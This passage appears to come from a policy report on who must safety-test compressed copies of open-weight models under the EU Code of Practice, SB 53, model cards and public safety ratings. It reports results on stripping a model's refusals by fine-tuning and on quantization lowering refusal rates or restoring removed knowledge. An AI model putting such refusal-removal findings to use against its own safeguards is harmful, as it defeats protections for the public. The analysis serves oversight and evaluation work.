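Testing the whole range also multiplies the work. Gringras used about 2,500 graded answers for each combination of model and scaffold. At that rate, testing one model with four scaffolds at three precisions would take about 30,000 answers. Z.AI or Moonshot could run that many for a major release, but a volunteer who posts a compressed copy probably could not.

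## The EU Code of Practice, NIST guidance and model cards: who must test which copy

A volunteer who posts a compressed copy of a model probably can't afford a full safety test, and European law, which has the most detailed rules, almost never requires one. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has this risk. Providers can show they meet these duties by following the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The European Commission describes the Code as voluntary, and the chapter as relevant only to a few providers of the most advanced models.

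According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission could begin enforcing the underlying duties on August 2, 2026. Models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after that cutoff, so the extension does not apply to it.

### Matching the attacker and the ordinary user

The Code sets two minimum standards for elicitation. A signatory's evaluators must match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors and the context in which the developer expects people to use the model. Both standards also appear as requirements in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight AI companies.

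Matching misuse actors means testing for the worst case. The Code lists fine-tuning as one method, so OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss is the kind of test it calls for. However, the Code doesn't set the attacker's budget. The developer writes the risk scenarios and so largely decides how much money and skill the attacker has. Samwald and colleagues do give figures for a different adversary, an outside team of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million trying to steal unpublished weights. OpenAI assumed a richer attacker for gpt-oss, with millions of dollars to spend.

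To match the expected context, a developer has to test the model as it would typically be deployed. It has to consider the AI systems it plans to build the model into, as well as existing systems that use similar models, if it knows of them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model. The Code gives scaffolding and tool access as examples. Its evaluation provisions don't mention numerical precision or quantization.

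There is still a case for including compressed copies. A developer that releases a small model at 16 bits can expect many people to run it at 4 bits, since that is Ollama's default for several such models. Under the Code's introduction, developers should consider, where foreseeable, the computing resources available when the model runs, because these can affect how well safeguards work. The Code's glossary defines "model" to include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. These three groups roughly match the developer, worst-case and typical targets, and a popular 4-bit copy belongs to the third group.

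The argument against requiring developers to test compressed copies is that the chapter covers systemic risks, chiefly weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and mass manipulation. A compressed copy is rarely more capable than its source, so testing the source is usually enough for these risks. The exception is a model from which the developer claims to have removed dangerous knowledge, because rounding its weights to 4 bits might restore that knowledge. Even attackers with the fewest resources can do this, so a developer that tests only the 16-bit copy may miss what they could get from the model.

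The official weights of gpt-oss and Kimi K3 are already low-precision, so the question of who must test which copy concerns only smaller copies, such as Unsloth's 2-bit version of K3.

### Open weights under the Code

The Code has no separate chapter for open-weight models. It requires safeguards that suit how a developer releases its model and that are robust enough against fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks. Refusals alone can hardly meet that standard in a downloadable model, since Anthropic removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400. The developer would have to show that the risk is acceptable without refusals, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss, or rely on something harder to undo, such as filtering the training data. The Code also counts a delay in publishing the weights as a safeguard, although it is only temporary.

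Signatories have to explain their decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. They must compare the systemic risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when evaluators have brought out everything the model can do. This comparison is close to the "safety gap" that Dombrowski and colleagues measured.

If the risk proves unacceptable after release, the Code requires signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. Nobody can recall published weights, so controlling the risk depends almost entirely on the assessment before release.

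After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing a model's weights provides access to the released version. Publishing a version trained not to refuse would also give it to attackers, but the Code allows access through an API or on the developer's hardware instead. With such access, outsiders might be able to find unstated details, such as the precision of OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss.

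An open release can also reduce other companies' duties. A signatory doesn't have to follow the Code's rules on protecting weights from theft if its model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The comparison is between one version of each model, but the Code doesn't specify which. A company seeking the exemption would want to compare its model with the strongest available copy of the open one.

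### When a developer compresses its own model

If a developer publishes official compressed versions of a model, its Model Report must describe the versions on the market, explain how their safeguards and risks differ, and compare their evaluation scores. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, changes the original developer makes later are still part of the same model's lifecycle.

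A developer doesn't have to do a full new assessment for every file. It must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier justification no longer holds, for instance because the model's capabilities or tendencies have changed materially. If a deliberate change makes the update necessary, the developer must finish the new assessment before publishing the changed version.

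A developer knows when it has compressed a model, but it may need a refusal test to learn whether the model's behaviour has changed. Without that test, it may have no grounds to believe that anything has changed, and so no duty to reassess the model. The Code partly addresses this by also requiring developers to run quick tests at trigger points they define themselves, which could include every new precision or format.

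Another provision could widen the gap by letting a signatory skip some duties, including independent external evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant quick benchmarks, and the signatory must know of no difference, including in safeguards, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

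Most compressed copies would meet the benchmark condition if the benchmarks measured capability. Meeting the other condition would depend on what the developer had looked for. In Kadadekar's experiments, the refusal rate of a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B fell by 68 points while its quality score rose. That model is far too small for the safety chapter to cover, but the developer of a large model could miss a similar loss if it checked only quality.

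### When someone else compresses it

Many compressed copies come from companies and volunteers unconnected to the developer. The AI Act puts its duties on a model's provider, and modifying a model doesn't automatically make someone a provider. Under European Commission guidelines quoted by the news site PYMNTS, modifiers become providers only if their changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's numerical test is whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute.

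artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the thresholds as one third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and one third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. The table compares these with figures from earlier cases, assuming that a processor performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the 16-bit peak of a common data-centre chip in 2025.

| Work or threshold | Processor-hours | Operations |
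|---|---|---|
| Compressing a model of about 175 billion weights with GPTQ | 4 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Removing most of GLM-5.3's refusals | 2,200 | 7.9 × 10²¹ |
| Threshold for general-purpose models | 9,300 | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Threshold for models with systemic risk | 926,000 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Training gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 million | 7.6 × 10²⁴ |

Compressing the model takes less than a two-thousandth of the lower threshold, so someone who only compresses a model almost certainly doesn't become its provider and doesn't have to test the copy. The original developer might have to consider the copy as a version in wide use, depending on how broadly the Code is read. If a developer and a hobbyist published identical 4-bit files, only the developer would have to account for the file it published.

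This result is reasonable for most hobbyists, who could not afford a safety assessment, but less so for a company whose compressed files people download millions of times. Such a company could at least run a paired refusal test of a few hundred requests for each popular format.

The table also shows a weakness in measuring changes by computing power. Removing a capable model's refusals could change its systemic risk considerably, but Anthropic did it with about a quarter of the compute set by the lower threshold. Orrick describes the one-third test as an indicative criterion, which would allow a dangerous change to count as significant even if it took little compute. The Commission's FAQ presents the test more firmly, as the circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider. A modifier who becomes a provider has obligations only for the modification.

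The rules for models from outside the EU can also move duties from one company to another. If a European company builds Kimi K3 into a product it sells in the EU, Moonshot counts as the model's provider. If Moonshot had explicitly excluded use in the EU, the European company would be the provider instead, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

### Models above and below the thresholds

By the estimate in the table, gpt-oss-120b took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train, even if every processor ran at full speed throughout. That is below the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, unless OpenAI did much of the training in a faster, lower-precision format. OpenAI's worst-case test may therefore have gone beyond what the Act required for that model.

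Kimi K3 probably falls on the other side. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is

operations = 6 × weights used per token × number of training tokens

K3 uses about 104 billion weights per token, so its training would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens. Developers commonly train leading models on more tokens than that.

California's SB 53 has a threshold ten times as high. According to Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Chae and colleagues conclude that the law misses most open-weight models, because only a few known models, all closed,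 seem to have reached the threshold. The main duties therefore don't require developers to test any copy of most open models. K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

### What model cards tell the next user

Where the law requires no test, people who download a model depend on its model card, the documentation page that accompanies it. Chae and colleagues studied the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. All but two had a card, and 376 had fields specifically about safety. Only 106 had an acceptable-use policy.

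The researchers checked which risks the cards covered by searching for keywords based on a 2024 risk profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The profile's twelve categories include dangerous weapons, harmful bias and information security. They are kinds of harm, so a card could cover all twelve without identifying which copy its developer tested.

The search found weapons-related keywords in 256 cards and security keywords in 288. These counts probably overstate how many cards discuss these risks, because the word "capabilities" matches both keyword lists. A card that describes a model's "coding capabilities" would count toward both totals.

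The amount of safety language in model cards depended more on the developer than on a model's popularity. Cards from Meta (Llama) and Google (Gemma) contained more safety keywords than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen but doesn't refer to it in the cards, so someone who downloads a Qwen model may never see it. Readers can't tell from these differences whether a safety score applies to each official compressed version, because a card with many safety keywords could still give a single refusal rate for a whole family of files.

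A specific statement, such as the one about precision on OpenAI's gpt-oss download page, is far more useful. A company can learn from NVIDIA's page for its converted copy of K3 whether switching from Moonshot's copy would mean losing capability, but not whether it would mean losing safeguards.

Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" for open models, with a warning that safety properties "do not automatically transfer" to derivative models and apply only to the specific release that the developer tested. They ran no experiments on this, but the refusal losses in some of Kadadekar's compressed copies support it. Many other compressed copies kept nearly all their refusals, so the qualifier "automatically" is necessary.

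The card has a checklist for testing after changes, with five boxes to tick:

- The developer evaluated safety after adding synthetic training data.
- The developer evaluated safety after distillation (training on another model's outputs) or preference tuning.
- The developer explicitly evaluated the influence of other models on this one's safety training.
- The developer compared the model's safety with that of its base model, where there is one.
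- The developer tested for any loss of safety.

Running the same refusal test on a compressed copy and its source would satisfy the last two items. The card also has fields for the size of the test set, the date of the evaluation and the name of any AI judge. Those details would help readers spot grading errors like the one Ferrara encountered when a judge changed partway through his work.

However, the template has no field for precision or quantization. It has fields for the number of weights and the training compute, which are the same for a 16-bit original and a 2-bit copy. Its list of changes that need a new evaluation includes distillation, synthetic data, merging and retraining, but not compression. The most relevant guidance is general advice to test for lost safety even when a modification seems minor. Adding a line for the file format, average bits per weight and serving software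 would make the card much more useful for compressed copies. For gpt-oss and K3, the card should record the released 4-bit format as the baseline.

Chae and colleagues also drafted a revision of the Apache licence, the most common licence among the models they studied. It would require anyone who distributes a modified model to state prominently in the model's card that they changed it. The draft lists fine-tuning, adaptation and merging as examples of modifications, so compression would probably count too. Users would then know that a copy differs from the original, but the licence would not require anyone to test it.

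One objection is that long disclosures often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. Chae and colleagues reply that model cards are for technically capable developers, not ordinary consumers. This reply is less convincing for home users, who can install a compressed model with one command and never open its card. Programs such as Ollama could show a short warning when the copy itself has not been tested for safety.

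Developers also have a reason to report the results that make them look good. A model card could be accurate and still mislead readers if it gave a refusal rate for the strongest copy but none for a popular 2-bit one. Outside audits would reduce this problem, which is one argument for Ferrara's proposal to test compressed builds.

### What a public safety rating tests

Public ratings offer a comparison that doesn't depend on the developer's own figures. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no single broad safety protocol that evaluators applied consistently to the leading models. They call for evaluations tied to fixed model versions. They also cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16 percent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without either, a reader can't tell whether a small difference between two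 compressed copies is real.

On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a safety rating that combines five sets of tests. It tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally, without any separate system for detecting harmful requests (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). It aims to simulate what a motivated person could do with each model.

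Under this arrangement, no hosting company can intercept a request to an open model, so any refusal comes from the model itself. With a closed model, either the model or a filter on the company's service may stop the request. The difference between an open and a closed model's score may therefore reflect filters as well as training.

In their July test of Kimi K3, the British and American agencies instead removed the closed models' outer safeguards to compare what the models could do. Artificial Analysis comes closer to measuring what protects each model from misuse. Its results for open models are relevant to people who download the weights and add no filter, but may understate the protection on a hosted service that has one.

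One of the rating's five parts checks whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques, which makes the rating more informative than a test that uses only direct requests. It still falls short of a worst-case test, because a motivated person with the weights can also retrain the model or download a version without refusals. Running a model locally doesn't determine its numerical precision either, so each score needs an exact description of the file tested.

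To keep a model from winning by refusing everything, Artificial Analysis combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, and gives refusals more weight. If the combination is a simple weighted average, then

score = w × refusal rate + (1 − w) × share of harmless requests answered

where w is more than one half. Suppose w is 0.7, and a model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and answers 80 percent of harmless ones. Its score is 90.5. If a compressed copy refuses 85 percent and answers 95 percent, its score is 88.0. The overall score has fallen by only 2.5 points, although the copy now fails to refuse three times as many harmful requests. Anyone who uses such a rating to compare compressed copies should look at the two rates separately.

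The first version of the rating also leaves out bias and other subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgement, so it would miss the loss of rebuttals to stereotypes that Ferrara found below about 3 bits.
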